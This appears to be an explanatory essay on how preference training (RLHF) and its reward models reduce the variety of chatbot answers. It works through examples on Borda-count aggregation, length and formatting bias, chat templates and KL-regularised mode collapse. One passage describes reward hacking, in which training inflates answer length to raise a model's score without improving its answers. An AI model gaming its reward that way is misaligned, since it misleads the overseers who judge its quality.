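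A hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to university illustrates the problem. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. If the developers train the chatbot on all users' choices together, it learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information that could decide whether they can afford to study.

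Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

An example with three jokes and five labellers shows how the rule works. The jokes are the police-report pun, the decaf joke and a second pun, "What do you call sad coffee? Depresso." Three labellers rank the decaf joke first, the police-report pun second and the depresso pun last. The other two rank the police-report pun first, the depresso pun second and the decaf joke last. The decaf joke beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. The police-report pun wins only 40 per cent of the votes against the decaf joke but all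 of them against the depresso pun, so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore gives the police-report pun the highest score, although a majority prefers the decaf joke.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out this weakness in preference training, where the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. In the example, the joke that nobody ranks last wins. Its win also depends on which other jokes are in the pool, since the decaf joke would win three to two without the depresso pun.

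### When the better-liked answer loses

With only two answers, the Borda count is a count of wins, and it can still favour the answer with the lower average value because it doesn't measure how much each person cares. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg. A playful answer is worth 4 points to the 30 per cent of labellers who love it and −0.5 to the other 70 per cent, who find it mildly annoying. A plain answer is worth 0.5 to everybody.

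| Answer | Worth to 30% | Worth to 70% | Average worth | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | 4 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 48% |
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 52% |

The playful answer's average value is 0.3 × 4 minus 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.85. Its win rate comes from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each group separately. Those who love the playful answer value it 3.5 points above the plain one and choose it 97 per cent of the time. The others value it 1 point below and still choose it 27 per cent of the time, because labellers are not perfectly consistent. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall win rate of 48 per cent. The reward model is fitted only to this total, so it scores the plain answer about 0.08 points higher, even though labellers on average value the playful one 0.35 points more.

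The playful answer would win few extra comparisons if its admirers liked it more. If they valued it at 10 instead of 4, its average value would rise from 0.85 to 2.65, but its share of wins would rise only from 48 to 49 per cent, because each admirer has one vote per comparison and already chooses the playful answer almost every time. Having more admirers would make a bigger difference. The playful answer has the higher average value once admirers exceed 22 per cent of labellers, but it wins most comparisons only once they exceed 33 per cent. If labellers always chose the answer they valued more, as they do in Siththaranjan and colleagues' basic model, the second threshold would be 50 per cent.

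The numbers are invented, and different numbers would favour playfulness. If a playful answer is worth 2 to 70 per cent of labellers and −4 to the rest, its average is only 0.2, yet it beats the plain one in 58 per cent of comparisons. Counting wins favours whatever most people like a little, so plain answers benefit only if playful ones tend to delight a minority and mildly bother the rest. That seems plausible for playful replies to practical questions, but it is an assumption about people's tastes and doesn't follow from the theorem.

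Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that ranking answers by wins or by averages gives the same order under certain conditions, chiefly that opinions are spread equally around the average for every answer. If people differed about the plain answer as much as they do about the playful one, and in the same way, the reward model would get the order right. The example breaks this condition because everyone agrees about the plain answer. Humour probably breaks it often, since people disagree more about jokes than about clear cooking instructions.

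A cleverer algorithm can't recover an answer's average value from the choices alone. Two populations of labellers who always choose the answer they value more can produce identical preference data even if the averages differ. For example, the playful answer might be worth 4 to its admirers in one population but 0.6, only just above the plain answer, to those in the other. It wins 30 per cent of comparisons in both, but its average value is 0.85 in the first and −0.17 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from comparisons can avoid this problem in every case.

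The average isn't obviously the right target either. The same researchers warn that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count guards against that by giving every labeller a limited say. However, the Borda count only approximates what happens in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot's possible answers are endless and related to one another, and the chatbot changes while its developers collect the data.

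### One score for many tastes

Even with perfect averaging, everyone would get the same answer. In the egg example, the average score is 0.5 if everyone gets the plain answer, 0.85 if everyone gets the playful one, and 1.55 if each labeller gets the answer they prefer. Most of the loss therefore comes from using a single score for people with different tastes, and less from averaging their preferences badly.

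In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower limit on this loss for any group of users. The limit is higher for groups with more distinctive preferences, and it is proportional to one minus the group's share of the population. For equally distinctive groups, that factor is 0.7 for a 30 per cent minority and 0.3 for a 70 per cent majority. The proof assumes a simplified reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text.

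In the first experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The more positive text was preferred in 80 per cent of the preference pairs, and the shorter text in the other 20 per cent. A short, enthusiastic review would have satisfied both preferences, but the model learned to write very positive reviews and not to keep them short.

The second experiment used two groups of simulated users, played by GPT-4, with different preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the size of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

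| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once one group outnumbered the other by two to one, the reward model did slightly worse than a coin toss for the minority. Its score for the majority rose six points with that first change, but didn't rise further as the majority grew. The simulated users were probably more uniform than real people, whose tastes overlap and don't divide neatly into two groups. The figures therefore illustrate the mechanism better than they predict the size of its effect in a commercial chatbot.

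*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies how similar different chatbots' answers are, introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of short requests that people had sent to GPT-4. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of these requests as allowing many good answers and 8,817 as having only one. Typicality bias can have the most effect on requests of the first kind, because when many answers are equally good, a slight preference for the familiar can decide between them.

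Jiang and colleagues then collected 31,250 human judgements on answers to 50 of these requests. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps only three verdicts on each pair, but 25 are enough to show how people disagree. On some pairs, the verdicts were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

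Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score for an answer was the probability it assigned to that answer. All three kinds of score matched the human averages less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when the answers were of similar quality. The researchers suggest that reward models learn mostly from pairs with a clear winner. A reward model may give a clearly higher score to one of two answers that people like equally on average, and training would then favour that answer for no good reason.

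Part of the drop is expected from the statistics alone. A correlation usually shrinks when the cases are close together, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among the general public. Selecting answers of similar quality narrows the range in this way, and selecting answers that divide people may do so too, since they may bunch in the middle of the scale. Jiang and colleagues got the same result with other ways of choosing the subsets, but those have the same problem. They also did not test whether the reward models' errors favour conventional answers. Their results show that reward models are least reliable on close calls and divisive cases, where original answers would often have to win, but not that the models are biased against originality.

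A reward model can at least learn to flag such cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained versions that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. They tested them on data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The text accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when a version was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53 per cent when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that it mixed two standards, even though the training data did not mark which standard each labeller had used.

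How developers use the range affects how playful answers rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the bottom of the range, which made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers when prompts were manipulative. This is a sensible precaution against harm, but it would also penalise answers that divide opinion. In the egg example, the bottom of the range is −0.5 for the playful answer and 0.5 for the plain one, so the plain answer would win by a wider margin than it does under the ordinary reward model.

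### Could response times restore the average?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that typicality bias and Borda averaging persist however much preference data of the same kind developers collect, unlike the random error that comes from a small sample. To recover the average, developers need to know how strongly each labeller feels.

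*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes inferring how strongly people prefer one option from how long they take to choose. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a running total of evidence fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the option the person values more, and the person decides when the total reaches a threshold for either option. A strong preference produces a steep drift and a fast decision. If only the choices are considered, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

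The method weights each vote according to how long it took, so that fast votes generally count for more than slow ones. Echenique and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the weighted votes converge on the true average preference, whatever the mix of tastes, even if every labeller is anonymous and votes only once. In the egg example, the labellers who preferred the playful answer would on average decide in just under 60 per cent of the time the others took. Their votes would therefore count for more, and the method would correctly put the playful answer ahead by 0.35 points.

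The proof requires all labellers to be equally cautious, meaning that they share the same threshold. Otherwise, a naturally slow labeller would look indifferent, and one hurrying to meet a deadline would look passionate. The basic version also treats the whole response time as time spent deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but reading time seriously complicates the method for chatbot answers. Someone comparing two 450-word stories spends most of the time reading, so long answers would make every labeller look less enthusiastic.

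Their experiments didn't involve chatbots. In simulations, the usual method stopped improving after a point, however much data it had, while the new one kept getting closer to the truth. The real data came from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Using response times improved the match with the average preference from about 0.993 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The usual method was already nearly right on this data, which left little room for a large improvement.

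Response times carry some information about strength of preference, though perhaps not much. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measured this information in a visual task where the experimenters set the true difference between the options. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the options were equal to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference (a fair coin toss carries one bit), and the choice itself carried almost none. Estimating strength of preference from response times would therefore need a great many judgements, and judgements about prose are likely to be noisier than those about images.

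Differences in labellers' usual speed are a further obstacle. *ResponseRank*, which also uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is, includes simulations in which sources of data differ in typical response speed but share the same underlying preferences. A method that applies one threshold to everybody could treat those differences in speed as differences in strength of preference. The standard preference datasets don't record response times, so developers can't yet use them to check how much this matters for chatbot answers.

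## Answer length, formatting and the price of tokens

Labellers and reward models have often favoured longer answers with more lists and bold type, even when the additions contribute nothing. This tends to make chatbots wordy. Providers also have a reason to keep answers short, because they pay for the computing behind every token. Neither pressure directly concerns originality, but both affect how much room an answer has for play. Length also distorts some measures of variety.

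### The pull towards longer answers

According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers have found since the first uses of RLHF on language models that reward scores can rise with length regardless of the quality of the content. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues showed that labellers' tendency to choose longer answers can lead a reward model to treat length as a sign of quality. They also attributed much of the measured improvement from preference training to longer answers.

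A longer answer may be better because it covers more, so a fair test of length bias has to keep the content the same. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, ran a small test of this kind on Alibaba's Qwen chatbot app, which suggests further edits to pictures it has made. They trained a reward model on users' clicks, then compared ten suggestions with padded versions that asked for the same edit in more words. The reward model scored the padded version higher in all ten pairs, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. When they trained the chatbot on this preference signal alone, the average suggestion grew from 11.9 to 17.0 Chinese characters, mostly through needless modifiers. These suggestions are only a few words long, so the figures don't apply directly to full answers.

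Full answers can also grow longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The average answer on a test of chat quality doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of GRPO that accounts for length raised the model's test score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't depend on longer answers.

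### When the correction goes too far

Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two right ones, one concise and one verbose. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise right ones 171 and the verbose right ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the right answer is concise or verbose.

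None of the five models passed the test. An older model did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the right answer when that answer was much longer. Several newer models chose the right answer less often when it was verbose, so a concise wrong answer could beat it. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The test covers only mathematics, where extra words rarely help, but a short story that runs to 477 words may simply be a fuller one.

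*Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that two other corrections weaken the link between length and reward but make the reward model worse at predicting labellers' choices. One balances the lengths of winning and losing answers in the data, and the other has the reward model score length separately from quality. Both also more than double the reward model's failures on prompts where labellers favour the longer answer. These prompts could well include requests for a long story.

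Correcting one bias in a reward model can also push the chatbot further toward another. If the reward model favors length, bold type and flattery, a chatbot penalized for length can still gain reward through the other two.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from a reward model by editing its internal activations. They compared its activations for verbose and concise correct answers, took the average difference as a "length" direction, and subtracted that component before the model produced its score. This reduced the length bias without noticeably harming accuracy. They also found that reward models systematically favour or penalise text that resembles the writing of particular language models, and this bias was hard to remove in the same way. It may matter more for variety than length does, since training on such scores would push a chatbot towards the favoured style.

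### Bold type, lists and exclamation marks

Formatting bias is the tendency to score an answer higher for its layout. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several formatting features by counting line breaks (for paragraphs), pairs of asterisks (for bold type) and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!"). Earlier research cited in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that labellers and reward models also favour lists, links and emojis.

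Numbered steps help someone follow a recipe, and bold type can help them find the cooking time. But a reward model that has learned to favour these features in practical answers may also reward them where they don't help, such as in a story or a letter of condolence. The chatbot's answers would then probably all be laid out like reference pages, even if their content varied. Training could also increase the use of exclamation marks, an easily counted sign of cheerfulness, without making the chatbot any funnier.

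Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Reward models may therefore share labellers' apparent preference for assertive answers.

### What 700 extra tokens cost

A hundred tokens are roughly 75 English words. Generating each token takes computation, so a longer answer costs more and takes longer to produce.

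OpenAI charged developers $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 when it launched the model in August 2025. At that price, 700 extra tokens, or about 525 words, add 0.7 cents to the cost of an answer and $7,000 to the cost of a million answers. Prices vary between models and change often. At $25 per million tokens, the extra 700 tokens would add $17,500 per million answers. The increase in the Qwen3-8B experiment was larger, at 1,172 tokens per answer, which would cost $11,720 per million answers at the GPT-5 price.

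These figures are prices, and a provider's own cost may be much lower. That cost depends on the size of the model, the efficiency of the hardware and how busy the machines are. An extra paragraph costs little when machines would otherwise be idle, but it delays another user's answer when they are at capacity.

Who bears the cost of unnecessary length depends on how the provider charges. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 30 questions a day. If each answer runs 700 tokens longer than necessary, the excess over a 30-day month is 630,000 tokens, or $6.30 at the GPT-5 price. The provider still receives $20, so it has a reason to shorten answers. A business customer who pays by the token would pay $6.30 more for the same excess, so the provider gains as long as the customer doesn't switch to a more concise rival. Many providers sell the same models both ways, so the incentives can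 conflict within one company.

Even if tokens are purely a cost to a provider, it saves money by keeping answers short, and short answers needn't be dull. The police-report joke and the decaf joke are about equally long, so a provider saves nothing by favouring the more familiar one. Cost could still discourage optional digressions, such as the whimsical aside about the hen in an answer about boiling eggs, but it would discourage needless caveats and summaries just as much.

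### What developers do about verbosity

Developers can discourage length during training. At Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues added a separate reward for short suggestions. A suggestion for changing the whole picture earns the full reward up to 11 characters, and the reward then falls steadily to zero at 17. For a suggestion that names an object or region, the limits are 13 and 18 because the name takes up space.

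The length reward didn't keep the suggestions varied. In a version that combined the click reward with the length reward and two other safeguards, a measure of repetition within each list of suggestions rose from 17.2 to 28.1 per cent. It fell to 19.1 per cent when Zhang and colleagues added a reward for differences between the suggestions.

Developers can also let customers choose how long answers should be. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting that lets programmers request low, medium or high levels of detail without rewriting their prompts. A written instruction to be brief can have a similar effect. Neither method changes the chatbot's training, so they can shorten an answer without removing a learned preference for particular phrases or layouts.

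Saving money is not the main documented reason for these training measures, although critics may suspect that providers make chatbots terse or bland for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues set their limits to fit the space on the app's screen. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* treats needless length mainly as reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without improving its answers, though it also reports the saving in tokens. The Alibaba team counted longer conversations as a success, although each turn requires more computing. In a trial with millions of users, its final system increased the number of turns per user by 39.9 per cent over the previous one. Saving money may still influence decisions that companies don't publish, but the incentive alone isn't evidence that it does.

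### When shorter text looks more varied

Length also complicates attempts to train for variety. The type-token ratio, a common measure of lexical diversity, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Suppose a story has 40 different words in its first 50, giving a ratio of 0.8. If the next 50 words include 25 new ones, the ratio for the whole story falls to 0.65, because longer texts have to reuse words such as "the" and "she". A system that selects for a high ratio would therefore favour stopping halfway, even though the story hasn't become less inventive.

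Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, found a length bias in preference data meant to increase variety. They had two models write five-sentence stories containing three given words, then applied DivPO, an existing method that builds preference pairs to reward more diverse answers. The stories DivPO chose were on average about 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected. A model trained on those pairs to give more varied answers could learn to give shorter ones.

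ArmoRM, the reward model used to judge quality, also gave shorter stories higher scores. Reward models usually favour longer answers, but the prompt asked for only five sentences, so longer stories may have scored lower for ignoring that limit. However, one diversity measure, which compares the meanings of words within a story, gives longer stories higher scores.

Their remedy was to have each model write a story and then redraft it with instructions to avoid repetition. They kept a pair only if the second story scored higher for both diversity and quality and the two lengths differed by no more than five words. After training on 3,000 such pairs, Llama 3.1 8B named 42 different cities when it invented 100 people, up from 33 before training. Trained with DivPO instead, it named 31. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 named fewer cities after training on the pairs, 27 instead of 31. The trained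 models also wrote longer stories despite the matched lengths, and no human readers judged whether the stories were better.

### How the chat format narrows answers

Chatbots receive requests inside a chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Models see this format throughout supervised fine-tuning. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots the same instructions with and without the template to test whether the template itself reduces the variety of their answers.

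When one model was asked for a random news story 1,024 times, the bare instruction produced stories on sport, health, politics and other topics, while the templated instruction produced mostly science stories. Across nine tasks and five models, the bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. With Llama 3 8B, semantic diversity on one story-completion task was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

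Preference training can't fully explain this effect. One of the five models was a version of Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and its score on the same task also fell, from 0.56 to 0.39, when Yun and colleagues added the template. The markers probably cue the style of answer the model learned to give after them. Meaningless substitutes for the usual markers also reduced variety, and plain "user" and "assistant" labels reduced it too, but by less.

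A higher temperature added less variety with the template than without it. Asking a small Llama model to be creative raised diversity on the story-completion task only from 0.20 to 0.23, while dropping the template raised it to 0.38. For travel recommendations, asking for creativity raised diversity more than dropping the template did, but for book recommendations, asking for creativity cut variety by more than half.

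Dropping the template can also make answers less accurate. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned another small Llama model in the usual chat format, and it solved 39 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with the template but only 24 per cent without it. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from worse answers, or from text that continues the prompt without answering it.

The loss of accuracy seems to come from a mismatch between training and use. A version trained and tested on bare instructions solved 44 per cent of the problems and still wrote more varied stories than the templated version. A reward model also scored its answers higher on a general set of questions. This suggests developers could recover some variety without losing quality, though a commercial chatbot needs some way to separate its own words from the user's.

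### The case of "rather than"

Preference data may also encourage habits of phrasing. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers on natural language processing, the field that develops language models. The phrase appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.993 times in papers from 2026, a sevenfold rise. The researchers then had OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Given 2019 abstracts, GPT-4o used the phrase 0.08 times per 1,000 words, while the more recent GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times.

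Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but one disliked 11.5 per cent of the 2026 uses and the other 8.3 per cent. Because a 2026 paper contains the phrase eight times on average, roughly half of such papers would include at least one use that annoyed a given reader. The two judges seldom objected to the same sentences, and both knew the study's hypotheses, which may have made them more alert to the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues had drafted much of their own paper with Claude, and removed ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

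To find out whether preference training could have encouraged the phrase, they checked how its presence affected an answer's odds of winning in four datasets, after adjusting for length. The last column converts each result into a win rate for two otherwise evenly matched answers:

| Preference data | Who judged | Odds ratio | Win rate with "rather than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 50% |
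| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 52% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 58% |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 55% |

The phrase "rather than" had a clear advantage in both human-judged datasets, but this may be because careful or knowledgeable answers contain more contrasts. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore tested four reward models on single sentences from NLP papers, replacing each "rather than" clause with one of about the same length that drew no contrast. The original scored higher in 67 to 71 per cent of cases. Length can't be the whole explanation, but the replacement also changed the content, so the original may have scored higher because of what the clause said.

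The most direct test gave no sign that preference training creates the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues had Tülu 3 write 100 papers at each of its three post-training stages, and "rather than" was no more common in the final version than after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3's preference data favored the phrase only slightly, and the papers contained few uses in total, so the test could have missed a small effect.

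Claude models and the newer GPT models both used the phrase often, but their preference data are private. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that commercial training rewards an appearance of care and honesty, which a model can easily produce by naming a cruder claim and rejecting it. In an older experiment that assigned instructions at random, telling models to be honest raised their odds of using "rather than" by 15 per cent compared with telling them to be helpful. One such contrast may improve an answer, and labellers never see how often the phrase recurs in other answers.

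## What optimisation does to small differences in reward

Most of the biases described so far are slight. In the egg example, the playful answer loses to the plain one by 48 per cent to 52. When one of two equally correct answers in Nvidia's data was clearly more predictable, it won about 59 per cent of the time. A chatbot that copied these proportions would still be playful or surprising fairly often. But RLHF isn't designed to copy them, and optimising its objective can turn a narrow preference into near certainty.

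### The solution of the RLHF objective

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, this is a sum over all possible answers y:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The bracket contains the answer's reward minus a surcharge that grows as the answer becomes more common than it was at the start. Suppose training has gone as far as it can. Moving a little probability from one answer to another must then bring no gain, because otherwise training could still improve the total. This is only possible if the bracket has the same value for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the best possible chatbot:

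π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

Z is impossible to compute in practice, since it is a sum over every text the chatbot could write. It cancels out, however, when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

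In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to work out how varied the best possible chatbot would be, both when answers have different rewards and when they have equal rewards.

### From a narrow win to near certainty

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, only the exponential term remains. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities then grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, and it grows faster when β is smaller.

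In the egg example, the reward model scores the plain answer 0.08 points above the playful one. The police-report joke scores 1 point above the decaf joke. If both answers in each pair start out equally likely, the lower-scoring one ends up with these shares:

| β | Playful egg answer (0.08 behind) | Decaf joke (1 behind) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.0000002% |
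| 0.01 | 0.03% | practically 0 |

At a β of 1, the chatbot reproduces the labellers' split. At 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the playful answer's share falls from almost half to a sixth. At 0.01, it appears about once in 3,000 replies. Labellers in the example valued the playful answer more on average, and it received a lower reward only because the reward model reflects how often they preferred each answer, not how strongly.

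GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

These figures depend on the scale of the rewards as well as on β, because the formula contains only the ratio of the two. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Whether a β of 0.01 is small therefore depends on how widely the reward model's scores are spread, and two developers' values of β can be compared only if both spreads are known.

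The exponential also magnifies errors in the reward. If two jokes are equally good but the reward model scores one of them 0.08 points too high, the chatbot shifts towards that joke just as it would if people preferred it. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models agree least with people when answers are close in quality, so many of the gaps that optimisation enlarges may be errors. Such errors reduce variety whether or not they favour conventional jokes.

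### Why rare good answers stay rare

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model. If the starting model produces the police-report joke 15 times as often as an equally rewarded joke about a teapot, the optimal chatbot does too, whatever the value of β.

Under this second conclusion, the ideal chatbot is exactly as varied among equally rewarded answers as the starting model was. The objective doesn't make the rare ones more likely relative to the common ones, so any narrowing from supervised fine-tuning remains. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they define a varied chatbot as one that gives all high-reward answers a high probability, which is a stricter standard than preserving existing variety.

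A rare answer can overtake a common one only if it scores higher. The two become equally likely when the difference in reward equals β times the logarithm of their starting ratio. An answer that began 100 times rarer needs a lead of 0.23 points to draw level at a β of 0.05, and 0.05 points at a β of 0.01. A weaker penalty (a lower β) helps an original answer that scores above the standard one and hurts an original answer that scores even slightly below it. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the better of two good answers had a reward of 1, against 0.75 for the other, but started out about seven times rarer. The formula predicted that the better answer would become more likely once β fell below 0.132, and the order did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

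GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. In theory, the two answers should have kept their starting ratio. Instead, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the starting model already favoured.

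In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation based on how training proceeds rather than where it should end. A chatbot learns from the answers it gives, so it gets more practice at the common ones. Their simplified model has one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty. Training changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average.

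Suppose a chatbot tells the police-report joke 30 per cent of the time, the decaf joke 20 per cent of the time, and no joke the other 50 per cent. Either joke earns 1 point, and a response without a joke earns nothing. The average reward is 0.5, so each joke has an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying that by how often each joke is told gives the police-report joke a push of 0.15 and the decaf joke a push of 0.10. The police-report joke's lead therefore grows even though the rewards are equal, and the larger lead increases its next push.

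Sinha and colleagues' equation shows the resulting collapse slowing down, although they call it inevitable. As failures disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages shrink towards zero. If the chatbot told only the two jokes, training would reinforce neither. The argument convincingly shows that the more common answer gains while the chatbot is still learning to avoid failures, but it is less convincing about how much further the lead would grow afterwards.

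In principle, a KL penalty would correct the imbalance, but the correction can be tiny. If a model starts with an even split between 1 and 2 and drifts to 90 per cent and 10 per cent, the penalty favours the rarer number by β times the logarithm of 9. At a β of 0.001, that is about 0.002 points, while a valid answer earns one point more than an invalid one. Random variation in training could easily outweigh such a small difference. Once the model stops producing one of the numbers, it stops getting direct feedback on it.

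### How typicality bias sharpens the output

If labellers favour familiar text, two equally good answers can get different rewards, because the reward is each answer's true quality plus the typicality term, α · log π₀(y).

*Verbalized Sampling* puts this reward into the closed-form solution. The exponential of (α/β) · log π₀(y) is π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, and it multiplies the π₀(y) that is already there:

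π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

With no typicality bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their starting probability ratio. Any positive bias α raises γ above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

A starting model might tell five equally good coffee jokes 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the time. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, γ is 6.7. Raising each share to the power γ and rescaling the results to add up to 100 gives about 73, 21, 5, 1 and less than 0.1 per cent. If the jokes are completely unrelated, their effective number, as measured by the Vendi score, falls from 4.7 to 2.1.

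This result is only an illustration, because 0.57 is a per-token estimate. For jokes of 20 tokens each, the equivalent α is 0.0285. The corrected figure changes the outcome a great deal:

| α | β | γ | Commonest joke | Rarest joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.57 (uncorrected) | 0.1 | 6.7 | 73% | 0.05% |
| 0.0285 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 33% | 8% |
| 0.0285 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 56% | 0.8% |
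| 0.0285 | 0.001 | 29.5 | 99.5% | practically 0 |

With the corrected α, typicality bias has little effect when β is 0.1 and an overwhelming effect when β is 0.001. Knowing that the bias exists is therefore not enough to tell how much variety a chatbot loses. The strength of the penalty, β, matters at least as much, and commercial developers don't usually publish it.

The bias also persists when a rare joke is somewhat better. For the 10 per cent joke to become as likely as the 30 per cent one, its true quality has to be higher by (α + β) times the logarithm of 3, which is 0.14 points when β is 0.1. Reducing β reduces the required difference, but never below α times the logarithm of 3, or about 0.03 points.

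The bias would also favour stock jokes with a fixed form over stories or observations that come out differently each time. Suppose the starting model tells one joke in a single wording 20 per cent of the time, and another in four different wordings, 5 per cent of the time each. Without the bias, the two jokes stay level. A γ of 2 squares the probability of each wording separately, which penalises the four rarer wordings more, so the first joke gets 80 per cent of their combined share and the second gets 20.

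The derivation assumes that the same model measures familiarity and serves as the starting point for training. In a usual pipeline, a base model would measure familiarity and training would start from a fine-tuned model. The formula then multiplies the fine-tuned model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. Familiar text still gains probability, but the result no longer simply exaggerates the fine-tuned model's existing tendencies.

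### Preference collapse

Labellers' disagreements can disappear in the same way as rare jokes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for an extreme case in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. In the paper's simplest example, which has no KL penalty, 51 per cent of labellers prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other. The first answer has a slightly higher reward, so a chatbot that maximises reward gives it every time.

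A KL penalty prevents this outcome but biases the chatbot towards the starting model's answers. Xiao and colleagues show that a chatbot matches the labellers' split only if β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. Suppose β is 1 and labellers prefer the decaf joke by 73 per cent to 27, but the starting model tells the police-report joke nine times as often. Multiplying the two sets of odds gives the trained chatbot only a 23 per cent chance of telling the decaf joke. If the starting model almost never tells it, the trained chatbot will almost never tell it either, even if most labellers prefer it.

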